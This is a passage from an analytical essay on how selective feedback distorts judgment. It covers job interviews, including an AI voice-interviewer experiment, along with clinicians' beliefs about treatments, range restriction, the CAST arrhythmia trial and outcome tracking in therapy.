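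The evidence that interviews do harm is fairly weak. The first study used only seven semester GPAs from five interviewees, and the second used eight students, so a few unusual students could change the correlations a lot. In the first study, the prediction without an interview also came last, when participants had already had some practice. The finding that people consider random answers informative is more secure, because it appeared in both studies.

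Dana and colleagues attribute this to what they call sensemaking. An interviewer can fit almost any answer into a coherent story and then ask questions that support it. They describe a job candidate who misunderstood the starting time and arrived 25 minutes late, believing she was early. The panel offered her the job, and one member was impressed by how composed she had been despite being late. Nobody had asked her about it, so the panel didn't find out that she was calm because she didn't know she was late.

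### Confidence before any results

The students rated their interviews without learning what grades anyone got, so selective feedback can't have created their confidence. It could, however, help explain why such confidence persists after years of experience. In a third study, 169 students who had only read a description of the experiment ranked the kinds of interview by how much they would help, and 57% preferred an interview with random answers to no interview.

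But the interviewers were only moderately confident. In the first study, when asked whether they could infer a lot about the person, they averaged about 2.8 on a scale with a midpoint of 2.5. An employer who has seen 16 of his 20 hires do well may be far more confident. Plausibly, the interview creates the initial confidence and good outcomes add to it. Researchers could measure the effect of outcomes by following new interviewers for several years, with one group hiring for jobs where most applicants would succeed and another for jobs where few would. If outcomes matter, confidence should grow faster in the first group, even if both groups are equally skilled.

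The best remedy for interviewers' overconfidence depends on its cause. If selective feedback alone caused it, showing interviewers how rejected applicants turned out should cure it. If the conversation itself is persuasive, they may accept the figures and still feel sure about the next applicant, as Kahneman did with his officer candidates. An employer might then do better to limit the interview's weight in the decision.

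### The Texas medical students

Admissions officers almost never see how rejected applicants would have done at their school. The University of Texas Medical School at Houston found out by accident, after a new law in 1979 forced it to admit 50 more applicants late in the season. The school had already rejected them, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews.

DeVaul and colleagues reported the results in 1987. As Dana and colleagues summarise them, the initially rejected and initially accepted students did not differ meaningfully in dropout rates, academic and clinical performance, or rates of earning honours. The comparison covered medical school and one further year of training.

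Without the law, the interviewers could have taken the success of the students they chose as proof of their judgment.

The school admitted both groups of students and gave them the same training, so the benefit of being admitted can't explain a difference between them. But good training may bring weaker students up to the level of stronger ones, so the interviewers could have been right about who was more able at the start even if the groups did not differ five years later. An admissions officer could reasonably reply that the school should prefer students who need less help, though these results provide no evidence that the interviewers could identify them.

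The study is also too small to rule out a modest amount of skill. Suppose researchers compare the 50 with 150 ordinary students, whose interview ratings were 1.5 standard deviations higher on average. With a validity of 0.2, the ordinary students should perform 0.3 standard deviations better. A comparison of this size would detect this difference slightly less than half the time. With a validity of 0.5, the difference would be 0.75 standard deviations, and the study would almost certainly detect it. If the 50 had only just missed a place, however, even good interviewers would have expected them to do nearly as well as the others.

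### Why validity looks lower among the people hired

Without an intervention like the Texas legislature's, an employer can't see how the applicants he rejected would have performed. He might instead calculate the correlation between his interview ratings and performance among the people he hired. This would also be a mistake, but it would make his ratings look less accurate than they are. Suppose he rates eight applicants and hires the four he rates highest. The second row shows how their performance would rank if he hired all eight, with 8 as the best.

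| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Performance | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

He hires E, F, G and H, who are the best four. Across all eight applicants, his ratings have a validity of 0.76. Among the four he hired, the validity is exactly zero, so he might conclude that his interviews are useless.

This is called range restriction. The people he hired all have high ratings, so little variation is left for the ratings to predict. If he selects only on the rating, and ratings and performance are jointly normal, the correlation among the people hired is

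*ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

where *r* is the validity among all applicants and *u* is the standard deviation of ratings among those hired, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. When an employer hires the top 20%, *u* is about 0.47. A validity of 0.5 then shrinks to 0.26, and a validity of 0.3 shrinks to 0.15. With only 20 hires, a correlation has to be above about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so most employers with a validity of 0.5 would find nothing.

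An employer may therefore overrate his judgment if he counts successes without knowing the no-skill hit rate, or underrate it if he calculates a correlation only among his hires. He can invert the formula to estimate the validity among all applicants, but only if he knows *u* and how he chose whom to hire.

### The dispute over correcting for it

Researchers who pool studies of hiring methods have long made such corrections, usually without knowing *u* for most of the studies. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that the corrections had been much too large.

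Their argument depends on the difference between predictive and concurrent studies. In a predictive study, researchers assess applicants and later measure the performance of those hired. The firm may have used the assessment to choose them, so range restriction can be severe. In a concurrent study, researchers assess people who already work at the firm and were hired some other way. Restriction is then indirect and usually slight. If a firm hires half of its applicants on a test score alone, the standard deviation of scores falls to 60% of its original value. If it hires the top 30% by another method that correlates .5 with the test, the standard deviation falls only to 90%.

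About 80% of validity studies are concurrent. But researchers could calculate *u* only when they had scores for the whole applicant pool, so their correction factors came from predictive studies. They then applied those factors to every study, including the concurrent ones. The widely used 1998 figures for interviews came from 245 studies, only 14 of which supplied information about restriction.

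| | Structured interviews | Unstructured interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation observed | .28 | .21 |
| Corrected for unreliable performance ratings | .37 | .27 |
| Also corrected for range restriction (1998 figures) | .51 | .38 |
| Revised estimates (2022) | .42 | .19 |

The second row corrects for error in supervisors' ratings of performance, which both sides agree is justified. Removing the correction for range restriction would lower the figure for unstructured interviews from .38 to .27. The rest of the fall to .19 must have another source, presumably the other meta-analyses that Sackett and colleagues included for many methods. The estimate for structured interviews is above .37, probably for the same reason.

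With a base rate of 50%, an employer who hires a fifth of applicants would have a hit rate of about 61% if validity is .19 and 74% if it is .42. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) stress in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that validity also varies greatly between settings. By their figures, unstructured interviews have a validity of about zero or less in a tenth of settings, and about .4 or more in another tenth. Interviewers therefore can't assume that the average applies to them, but they need better evidence than their own confidence to claim that they are in the top tenth.

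*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputed the advice not to correct concurrent studies for range restriction. Other critics objected that most of the new estimates are in effect uncorrected, and that the decision not to correct them is subjective. Sackett and colleagues defend the decision as conservative. When the amount of restriction is unknown, they prefer a small underestimate to a large overestimate.

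The disagreement is mostly about how strongly firms had already selected their employees on something related to the new assessment. One earlier analysis of interviews assumed that firms in the concurrent studies had hired only 5% of applicants, although the restriction in the predictive studies implied about 50%. Sackett and colleagues reasonably rejected this. But their own assumption, that the restriction in concurrent studies is small enough to ignore, may be less safe for interviews than for other methods, because most firms interview the people they hire. If the old interview correlated .7 with the new one and the firm hired the top 20%, the standard deviation of ratings would fall to 79% of its value among all applicants.

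So the true figure for unstructured interviews may be somewhat above .19. Structured interviews score higher in both sets of estimates, so an employer can choose between the two before the dispute is settled.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Managers who interview applicants often believe they can see something a test misses. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs but let managers make exceptions to its recommendations. They explained in an early draft that the firms had introduced the test at 131 locations at different times, which let the researchers compare locations with and without it. In another draft, they reported that testing increased new employees' time in the job by about 15%.

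They then compared managers who often hired against the test with managers who rarely did. Suppose two managers have similar applicants and hire ten people each. If the one who makes more exceptions has useful private knowledge, her hires should stay at least as long on average as the other manager's. Because the applicants are similar, this comparison doesn't require knowing how long the rejected ones would have stayed.

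Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average. In the early draft, Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers make exceptions because they are biased, not because they are better informed. In the abstract published later, they conclude more cautiously that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes, "not only because they have superior private information".

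The caution is warranted. Some exceptions may have been good ones, even if the average exception was not. Managers who ignore tests may also be harder to work for, in which case their employees would leave sooner even if they were well chosen. Time in the job is also only one measure of success, and a firm might prefer an excellent employee who leaves after a year to a poor one who stays for three.

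### When AI conducts the interview

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested what happens when software asks the questions and people still make the decision. Working with a recruitment company that was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, they randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. The human and the AI followed the same interview guide. In every case, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer.

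| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed, as a share of those who started | 82% | 82% |

Of the recruiters the researchers surveyed at the company, 48% predicted lower retention after AI interviews and only 13% predicted higher. Those who predicted lower retention were wrong, at least about the share of all applicants still employed after a month, which was 17% higher with AI interviews. But the last row shows that people who started the job were equally likely to last a month in both groups, so the whole gain came from more people receiving offers and starting.

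Retention can be observed only among people who started the job, and a recruiter who looked only at them would have seen no difference. The comparison of all applicants is fair because they were assigned to interviewers at random. It measures how many lasting employees the company got from each group, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have stayed. Still, if AI interviews had simply led recruiters to accept worse applicants, a larger share of the new employees would probably have left in the first month.

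It's less clear why the AI did well. Its interviews covered more topics on average. After an AI interview, recruiters also gave more weight to applicants' language test scores and less to the interview itself, which could have improved their decisions for the reason Hoffman and colleagues suggest. Another difference is that recruiters evaluated the interviews they conducted themselves, whereas those who evaluated the AI interviews had not taken part in them. A firm might get some of the same benefit by having one person ask the questions and another make the decision. The experiment didn't test this, because it had no group in which one recruiter evaluated another's interviews.

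A month is a short time to judge an employee. In a revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive, an outcome which again exists only for people who got the job. They also found the AI's interviews more consistent than the recruiters'. (After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the company.)

Letting applicants choose their interviewer makes an interviewer's track record harder to interpret. In the 2025 results, 78% of applicants chose the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who chose a person. Human interviewers would therefore get the stronger applicants and could take credit for them. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, offering this choice benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced applicants.

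### What would support the interviewers

An interviewer could accept all of this evidence and still have good reasons to meet applicants. For example, candidates who have talked to someone may feel more committed and be more likely to accept an offer. The AI experiment partly tests this. Applicants accepted 94% of offers after a human interview and 92% after an AI interview, a difference that could be due to chance. But nearly everyone who is offered these jobs accepts, and a scientist with four offers may care much more about whom she met. A firm that hires such people could randomly give some of them an extra conversation after making the offer, then compare acceptance rates.

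An interview can also reveal how much someone wants the job. *Better Together* (2025) describes two hiring experiments designed to separate this from what recruiters learn by reading an applicant's answers. In one, the researchers invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. Those who completed it may have been keener from the start, so an employer who hires only from this group could credit his questions for an effect of less keen applicants dropping out. In the other, the researchers randomised 34,493 applications on arrival, before anyone could drop out.

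Interviewers often say they can tell who will fit in. To test this, they need to define fit before they see any results, perhaps as staying for two years or working well with colleagues. Colleagues who judge fit should not know the interview rating, or the prediction could become self-fulfilling.

Interviewers may also notice something important that no record contains. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such facts "broken legs", after a man who goes to the cinema every week but won't go tonight because he has broken his leg. Meehl argued that if people were good at spotting these cases, they would predict better than statistical rules, but they usually don't. Dana and colleagues point out that this argument is flawed because some errors matter more than others. An interviewer who predicts slightly worse than a rule on average could still be worth having if she catches the one surgeon who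 would endanger patients. To show that she can, she would have to write down her reason for each rejection at the time, and the hospital would have to find out how some of the applicants she rejected perform, which is difficult when the suspected fault is dangerous.

For ordinary applicants, what matters is how much the interview adds to the information an employer already has. If *a* and *b* are the validities of a test and an interview, and they correlate *ρ* with each other, the best combination of the two has a validity of

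√((*a*² + *b*² − 2*abρ*) / (1 − *ρ*²))

Sackett and colleagues estimate the validity of cognitive ability tests at .31, and cite correlations with ability of .38 for unstructured interviews and .30 for structured ones. On these figures, adding an unstructured interview to an ability test raises validity from .31 to only .32, while adding a structured one raises it to .46. Both results assume the employer weights the test and the interview ideally. The students in the first GPA experiment fell short of this, since they had excellent information and used it less after an interview.

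An interviewer can test whether her interviews improve her forecasts by writing one forecast from the application file and another after the interview. If she compares them only among the people she hired, she will understate the interview's value. Her hires all impressed her in person, so range restriction will lower the measured validity of the second forecast more than that of the first. The most informative applicants are those on whom the two forecasts disagree. If she hires some whom she rated highly only from the file and some whom she rated highly only after the interview, and the second group does better, she has good evidence that her interviews add useful information.

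## Judging clinical experience with treated patients

Unlike an employer, a doctor may treat nearly everyone who comes to her, but then she can't see how her patients would have done without treatment. If many of them would have got better anyway, she can see most of them improve under a treatment that does nothing.

### How a useless treatment gets good results

Suppose a clinic gives 100 patients with back pain a remedy that has no effect. Three months later 70 of them have recovered, and the same 70 would have recovered without it. Patients who are still in pain often try another clinic, so they are less likely to come back.

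| | Recovered | Still in pain | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 patients, treated | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| The same 100, if untreated | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| The 75 who return | 63 | 12 | 84% |
| The 25 who do not return | 7 | 18 | 28% |

The doctor sees 63 recoveries among 75 patients. If she assumes that none of them would have recovered without the remedy, she credits it with all 63 recoveries. To judge it properly, she needs the untreated recovery rate, which even researchers find hard to estimate. The psychologist Hans Eysenck used high estimates of how many people improve without therapy to argue that psychoanalysis did little good. Lambert, in *Outcome in Psychotherapy*, concludes that Eysenck inflated those estimates. Overestimating the untreated rate makes a useful treatment look useless, and underestimating it makes a useless one look effective.

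Regression to the mean can make patients appear to improve even when their underlying condition hasn't changed. Blood pressure varies from day to day, and a doctor who treats people after a high reading will have measured many of them on a day when their pressure was unusually high for them. Suppose readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 15, and two readings from the same person correlate 0.6. If she treats everyone who measures above 150, their first readings will average about 157. If the drug does nothing, their next readings will average about 146, and about six in ten of these patients will be below 150. She can avoid this error by taking a second reading before treatment and measuring the change from that one, as long as she doesn't also use it to decide whom to treat. The same error can arise with back pain, because people tend to seek help when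 the pain is at its worst.

The doctor might compare her patients with people who did not get the remedy. This helps only if the two groups had similar prospects. They would not if, for example, 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases recover with or without the remedy, and she prefers to give it to mild cases.

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients given the remedy | 75 | 25 | 70 |
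| 100 patients not given it | 25 | 75 | 50 |

The remedy now seems to add 20 percentage points because she put the patients with the best prospects in the treated group. She has not changed anybody's outcome, unlike the doctors who withdraw life support from patients they expect to die. If she had recorded each case's severity, she could compare mild cases with mild cases, and the difference would disappear. But doctors also choose treatments based on impressions they never write down.

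Losing track of patients widens the gap further. If she compares the 84% recovery rate among returning patients to a complete record of the untreated group, the useless remedy seems to raise the recovery rate by 34 percentage points. The bias can also go the other way. If only 28 of the 70 recovered patients return because the others see no reason to, while 27 of the 30 still in pain return, she will see a recovery rate of 51%.

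Such losses can be large. Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2009), in *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, studied a university counselling centre that asked clients to fill in a symptom questionnaire before each session. More than 7,000 clients came over five years, but only 4,253 had the two scores needed to calculate whether they had improved.

### How much clinicians overestimate common treatments

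Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients*, surveyed 542 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care. They described four patients and asked how likely each was to suffer a particular event without treatment, and what the clinicians would tell the patient about the chance that treatment would prevent it. The table compares the median answers with the best available evidence. The period is one year for stroke and five years for the benefits of the other treatments.

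| Treatment and event | Risk if untreated: clinicians | Risk if untreated: evidence | Chance that treatment prevents it: clinicians | Chance that treatment prevents it: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, stroke | 5% | 0.4–2% | 50% | 0.2–1% |
| Blood pressure drugs, heart attack or similar event | 10% | 3–12% | 30% | 0–3.3% |
| Bisphosphonates, hip fracture | 10% | 0.3–1% | 40% | 0.1–0.4% |
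| Statins, heart attack or similar event | 10% | 2–5% | 20% | 0.3–2% |

The median answers about warfarin cannot both be right. If only 5% of such patients would have a stroke, no drug can prevent strokes in 50% of them. Between 60% and 70% of clinicians made this kind of error, depending on the treatment.

Many of the clinicians were probably thinking of the relative reduction in risk. Warfarin prevents 39 to 50% of the strokes that would otherwise occur, which is much larger than the share of patients it saves from a stroke. Morgan and colleagues mention a head of the US Food and Drug Administration who made this mistake in public about plasma therapy for COVID-19. He took a relative reduction of 35% to mean that 35 of every 100 patients would have been saved, when the figure was about 3. But this confusion doesn't explain everything, because between 38% and 54% of the clinicians' estimates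 were higher than even the relative reduction. Most of the clinicians can't have been bad at the arithmetic either. When the researchers gave them the risk and the relative reduction for an unnamed condition and asked how many of 100 patients would benefit, the median answer was 2 and the correct answer was 1.

Clinicians who gave higher estimates of the benefit said they recommended the treatment more often. The correlation for warfarin was 0.46. Clinicians who put its benefit near 1% said they recommended it to about 35% of similar patients, compared with about 60% for those who gave the median estimate of 50%. Overestimating a drug's benefit may lead clinicians to prescribe it more, or they may come to believe in a drug because they prescribe it often. The prescribing figures are also self-reported.

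Experience with patients could easily produce such beliefs. If 2% of patients would have a stroke within a year and warfarin halves that risk, a doctor who treats 100 patients will see 99 of them go a year without a stroke. Without the drug it would have been 98, and she cannot tell which patient she helped.

The survey gives little support to this explanation, though. If years of good outcomes inflated clinicians' estimates, experienced clinicians should overestimate more than trainees. Morgan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, although the trainees had practised for a median of two years and the experienced clinicians for eleven. Trainees may have adopted their seniors' beliefs, or formed their own within a year or two. But they may also have learned the numbers from the same articles and advertisements as the experienced clinicians.

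### Therapists and the patients who get worse

Psychotherapists can fail to notice that treatment isn't working, even though they see the same patient repeatedly. In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*, Hannan and colleagues (2005) asked 40 therapists, half of them trainees, to predict which of their 550 current patients would get worse by the end of treatment. The therapists named 3 patients, but 40 got worse. According to the psychologist Rousmaniere, none of the experienced therapists named anyone.

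The review *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) gives 3 out of 550 as 0.01%, but the correct figure is about 0.5%. The share who got worse was about 7%.

The therapists knew that about 8% of patients deteriorate, so they could have expected about 44 cases. But if a therapist thinks each of her patients has an 8% chance of getting worse, her best prediction for each one is that it won't happen. The study is therefore better evidence that therapists can't identify the patients who will deteriorate than that they think almost nobody will.

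In a survey by Probst, Humer and colleagues (2022), *Attitudes of psychotherapists towards their own performance*, 229 Austrian therapists estimated on average that 1.6% of their patients got worse and 88% recovered or improved. In clinical trials 5 to 10% of patients get worse, and de Jong and colleagues put the share who reliably improve at 67%. The therapists also rated the quality of their own sessions at 79 on a scale where 50 meant average, and none gave a rating below 50. The researchers had no data from patients, so they couldn't check any individual's claim, and better therapists may have been more willing to answer. But therapists were also too optimistic in a study of internet-based therapy summarised in Simply Psychology's *Accuracy of therapists’ predictions of outcome in iBCT for depression & anxiety*. They predicted outcomes better than chance, but less accurately than a statistical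 model that used weekly symptom scores.

Missing data can't fully explain why therapists overlook deterioration. Hatfield and colleagues looked at 70 sessions before which a client's questionnaire score was significantly worse than at the start of therapy with the same therapist. The therapists were responsible for scoring the questionnaires, although they often did so after the session. They noted that the client was worse in only 15 of the 70 cases (21%). In 41 cases they didn't mention whether the client had changed, and in 2 they recorded an improvement. The researchers also looked at 41 sudden declines between consecutive sessions, each at least twice as large as a significant change. Therapists noted 13 of these. Some may have noticed a decline without writing it down, so the true detection rate is probably higher, but the clinic had collected these scores and therapists could have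 looked them up.

### Other explanations for clinicians' optimism

People can misjudge a treatment even when they see every outcome. Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute (2020), in *When Success Is Not Enough*, asked 99 people to imagine having a disease that caused headaches. Participants read a diary of 20 days without a drug, then 20 days with it. Headache days fell from 14 to 8 for one group and from 8 to 2 for the other. The drug prevented six headache days in both cases, but the second group thought it was considerably more effective and was more willing to keep taking it.

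Both groups remembered the frequencies well. A further experiment suggested that people judged the drug by the proportion of headaches it removed, which was 43% in the first group and 75% in the second. Judging a drug this way is defensible, but it makes treatments for rare problems look impressive. Warfarin looked impressive in the same way to the clinicians who answered with something like a relative reduction.

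Blanco and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on the causal illusion. When most patients recover whether or not they take a drug, people tend to believe that the drug works, even after seeing records of patients who did not take it. The back pain remedy could well produce this illusion, since 70% of untreated patients recover. A clinic that traced all its missing patients would have better records but might still believe in the remedy.

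Clinicians also learn about treatments by reading, and published trials can mislead them before they have treated anyone. Peto and colleagues warned in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (1976) that when researchers publish only trials with large differences, the first few reports almost always overestimate the benefit, even if the treatment works. Morgan and colleagues point out that companies and journals often prefer to report relative reductions when the absolute ones are small. Marketing and selective publication could explain the results of the survey of primary care clinicians without selective feedback.

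None of these studies isolates the effect of selective feedback. The survey of clinicians did not measure what outcomes they had seen, and the therapists' optimism persisted despite regular contact with their patients. To do so, researchers could randomly choose some clinicians to receive results for all their patients, including those who left, and see whether their estimates fell over the following years.

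The closest evidence comes from an earlier trial by de Jong and others, described in the 2024 review. Therapists estimated each client's chance of improving at the first, fifth and tenth sessions. Those who received no feedback were too optimistic every time. Those who received progress scores were just as optimistic, and their estimates were more accurate only because their clients did better. A third group received scores, warnings about clients who were doing badly, and tools for dealing with the problem. This group's expectations had fallen by the tenth session. So better information may reduce therapists' optimism, but perhaps only when it includes a plain warning that something is wrong.

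### The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

In the 1980s, doctors often treated irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack, because patients with extra beats arising in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, were more likely to die (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). This suggested that suppressing those beats would save lives, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it did.

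Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres. Doctors first gave patients one or more of three drugs, openly, to find out whose irregular heartbeats the drugs would suppress. The drugs worked for 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a record of the trial, the researchers randomly assigned only these responders to a drug or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which one each patient was taking.

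In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count of deaths after an average follow-up of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Died | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Died of an irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. The researchers continued the trial with the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that part early too because of excess deaths.

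A doctor in ordinary practice would have struggled to notice that the drugs increased deaths. More than nine in ten patients on them survived, and their heart monitors showed that the treatment was doing what she expected. If she had treated 20 such patients for ten months, the chance that no more than one would die was about 49%, compared with about 85% without the drugs. Many doctors would therefore have seen the same number of deaths either way, and a heart attack survivor's sudden death gives little reason to suspect the medicine.

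Comparing patients with those in earlier studies might also have hidden the harm. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports that the placebo group in CAST had a low death rate compared with previous research on heart attack survivors. A doctor who treated similar low-risk patients and compared them with the older figures would have mistaken the patients' lower risk for a benefit of the drugs.

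CAST showed that doctors can be confident in a harmful treatment, but it did not measure why they were confident. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found the results surprising in part because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an irregular heartbeat. Most doctors probably reasoned that removing a risk factor reduces the risk, and the survival of their own patients gave them no reason to doubt it.

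### Effects too large to need a trial

Doctors have learned a good deal from treating patients without a control group, and they did not need a trial to know that some treatments worked. The James Lind Library's *Dramatic effects* lists reports of treatments whose effects stood out from everything doctors knew about an illness, including insulin for diabetes and a way to reset a dislocated jaw from an Egyptian papyrus of about 1550 BCE.

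Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, proposed a test for such cases. They treat the expected course of the illness as noise and the change after treatment as a signal, and compare the two with a rate ratio:

rate ratio = rate of change during treatment / rate of change without treatment

One of their examples is a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. A nurse suggested that the mother cover the other nostril and blow into the child's mouth, and the bead came out within ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had failed to come out in 720 earlier ten-second periods. Counting those zero successes as half a success, to avoid dividing by zero, gives a ratio of the success rate with the treatment to the rate before it of 1 / (0.5/720), or 1,440.

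In the second, slower example, a birthmark called a port-wine stain stays unchanged for ten years, then fades within three months of laser treatment. The ratio of monthly rates is (1/3) / (0.5/120), or 80. If anyone doubted the improvement, a doctor could photograph the stain every three months and ask people who did not know the dates to pick the best picture.

Glasziou and colleagues suggest that an effect is very probably real if the ratio is above 10 and the probability of seeing such a difference by chance is below 1%. They chose 10 because, in simulations, only implausibly large hidden differences between patients produced ratios beyond the range of 5 to 10. They call this a rule of thumb and want more research on it. They also warn that people report successes more readily than failures, so one striking case isn't enough. For the bead example, they found a series of 19 children, and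 the technique worked for 15 of them.

The back pain remedy shows why the threshold needs to be high. The remedy does nothing, yet 16% of the treated patients who return are still in pain, compared with 50% of the untreated group, a ratio of about 3. To pass the test against the true untreated failure rate of 30%, a remedy would have to leave fewer than 3 in 100 patients in pain or work far faster than people normally recover.

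The test is easiest to pass when a condition is stable, like a birthmark, or steadily gets worse, like a cataract. It is much harder to pass when symptoms come and go, as in asthma or depression, or when the treatment is meant to prevent something that may never happen, such as a stroke. The drugs in CAST made the risk of death 2.4 times as high, but even that effect was far too small to meet the standard. Glasziou and colleagues cite hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene as cases where studies without randomisation misled doctors, with ratios of only about 2.

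A treatment can also have a dramatic effect on one outcome and an unknown effect on another. The CAST doctors were right that a drug suppressed irregular heartbeats, which they could see on a monitor. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses a newer example, the cancer drug dostarlimab. The tumour disappeared in all of the first 12 patients with a particular type of rectal cancer. Tumours like these rarely vanish on their own, so the drug clearly works on them. But the result is still compatible with a true response rate as low as about 74%, and it doesn't show whether patients will live longer than they would with standard treatment, which includes surgery.

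Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023), in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, make a similar case for treatments given to people who would otherwise almost certainly die soon. They argue that a control group would add nothing because its outcome is already known. The argument is sound when the outcome really is certain. One of the three works for a company that makes defibrillators, which is a possible conflict of interest.

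Effects this large are rare, and many that look large at first turn out to be smaller. Medical Xpress' *Most large treatment effects of medical interventions come from small studies* (2012) reports an analysis of published trials, and *Robust treatment effects are rare* gives its figures. The researchers examined 500 topics. Where the first trial had found a very large effect, the median odds ratio (the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other) fell from 11.9 to 4.2 when they added later trials. Across the whole database, they found only one treatment with a large, well-supported benefit for survival, a machine that supplies oxygen to the blood of newborns with severe respiratory failure. These were randomised trials, so most of the shrinkage probably comes from selecting small studies whose results were large partly by chance. For the same reason, a doctor who remembers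 her most striking cases is likely to see weaker results in later patients.

### What outcome tracking adds

Most treatments have moderate effects, so clinicians need better records. Some therapists now have every patient fill in a short questionnaire before each session. Lambert's *Presidential address* describes one such system, in which researchers used records from 11,492 treated patients to work out how scores usually change, depending on how badly off a patient was at the start. The therapist gets a red warning if a patient's score falls among the worst 10% for that stage of therapy, and a yellow one if it falls in the next worst 5%.

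Tracking corrects some of the errors in a therapist's impressions. It records a score for patients who later stop coming, which is better than having no outcome at all, and it draws attention to people who are getting worse. In the study by Hannan and colleagues, monitoring of this kind identified all of the patients who had deteriorated by the end, and 85% of them by their third session. (A system that flagged everyone would also catch them all, so a clinic should ask how many false alarms it will get.)

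Patients seem to benefit slightly when their therapists get feedback. In the largest analysis in the 2024 review, which combined 58 studies, feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations. A patient whose therapist gets feedback therefore has about a 54% chance of doing better than one whose therapist doesn't. Patients were also somewhat less likely to drop out. De Jong and colleagues caution that many of the studies were weak. The questionnaire used for feedback was often also the measure of success, so patients who discussed their scores every week may have learned to give more favourable answers.

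But tracking can't show whether the therapy works. The system compares each patient with other treated patients, so a patient who is "on track" is doing about as well as people usually do in therapy. If the therapy were useless, the expected curve would show only recovery without treatment and regression to the mean, and about 10% of patients would still get a red warning. Lambert reports that questionnaire scores stay stable over short periods in people who receive no treatment. That is some reassurance, but people who aren't seeking help may not be at a low point when researchers first measure them, so their scores would be less likely to improve.

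*Training implications of harmful effects* notes good evidence that psychotherapy helps on average. That evidence comes from studies comparing psychotherapy with no treatment. A therapist can't get the same evidence from her own patients' curves, however complete they are.

She might compare her patients with untreated people who had similar scores. This is better than no comparison, but it can still mislead her if the groups differ in ways the scores don't capture. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* compared randomised and nonrandomised drug studies across 346 meta-analyses. The nonrandomised studies did not consistently show larger or smaller benefits, but in 37.6% of the comparisons the two types of study led to different statistical conclusions about whether the drug worked.

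A clinic with a waiting list could get a fairer comparison by drawing lots to decide who starts first. On the day the second group begins treatment, the difference between the groups' average scores estimates how much the therapy has helped so far, provided the clinic also measures patients who dropped out.

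## How to recover the outcomes of rejected cases

A clinic with a waiting list can measure people who have not yet had treatment, but most employers have no comparable group. Suppose an employer hires 30 of this year's 100 applicants and 24 of them do well, so his hit rate is again 80%. To judge how well he chose, he has to find out how the other 70 would have done, or assume something about them. The less he assumes, the more expensive or less precise his answer will be.

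### Bounds that assume nothing

The employer can start with the two extremes. If none of the 70 people he rejected would have done well, the base rate is 24%, and if all of them would have, it is 94%. Of the people he hired, 80% did well, so their success rate is between 20 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than that of the people he rejected. His validity, calculated from the four cells of the table, is between −0.39 and 0.86.

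For a selection ratio *s* and a hit rate *h*, the base rate lies between *sh* and *sh* + (1 − *s*). The width of this range is the share of cases the judge rejects. The range is therefore five points wide for a bank that approves 95% of loans and 95 points wide for a university that admits 5% of applicants. More data of the same kind doesn't narrow it. With 100,000 applicants and the same percentages, the employer's range would still be 24% to 94%.

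He can narrow the range with an assumption he can defend. If at least 40% of the people he rejected could do the job, the base rate is at least 52% and his hires' advantage is at most 40 points. Assuming that the people he rejected were no better than the people he hired would rule out a negative advantage, but it would also presuppose that his judgment is no worse than chance, which is part of what he is trying to find out.

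### Accepting some rejected cases at random

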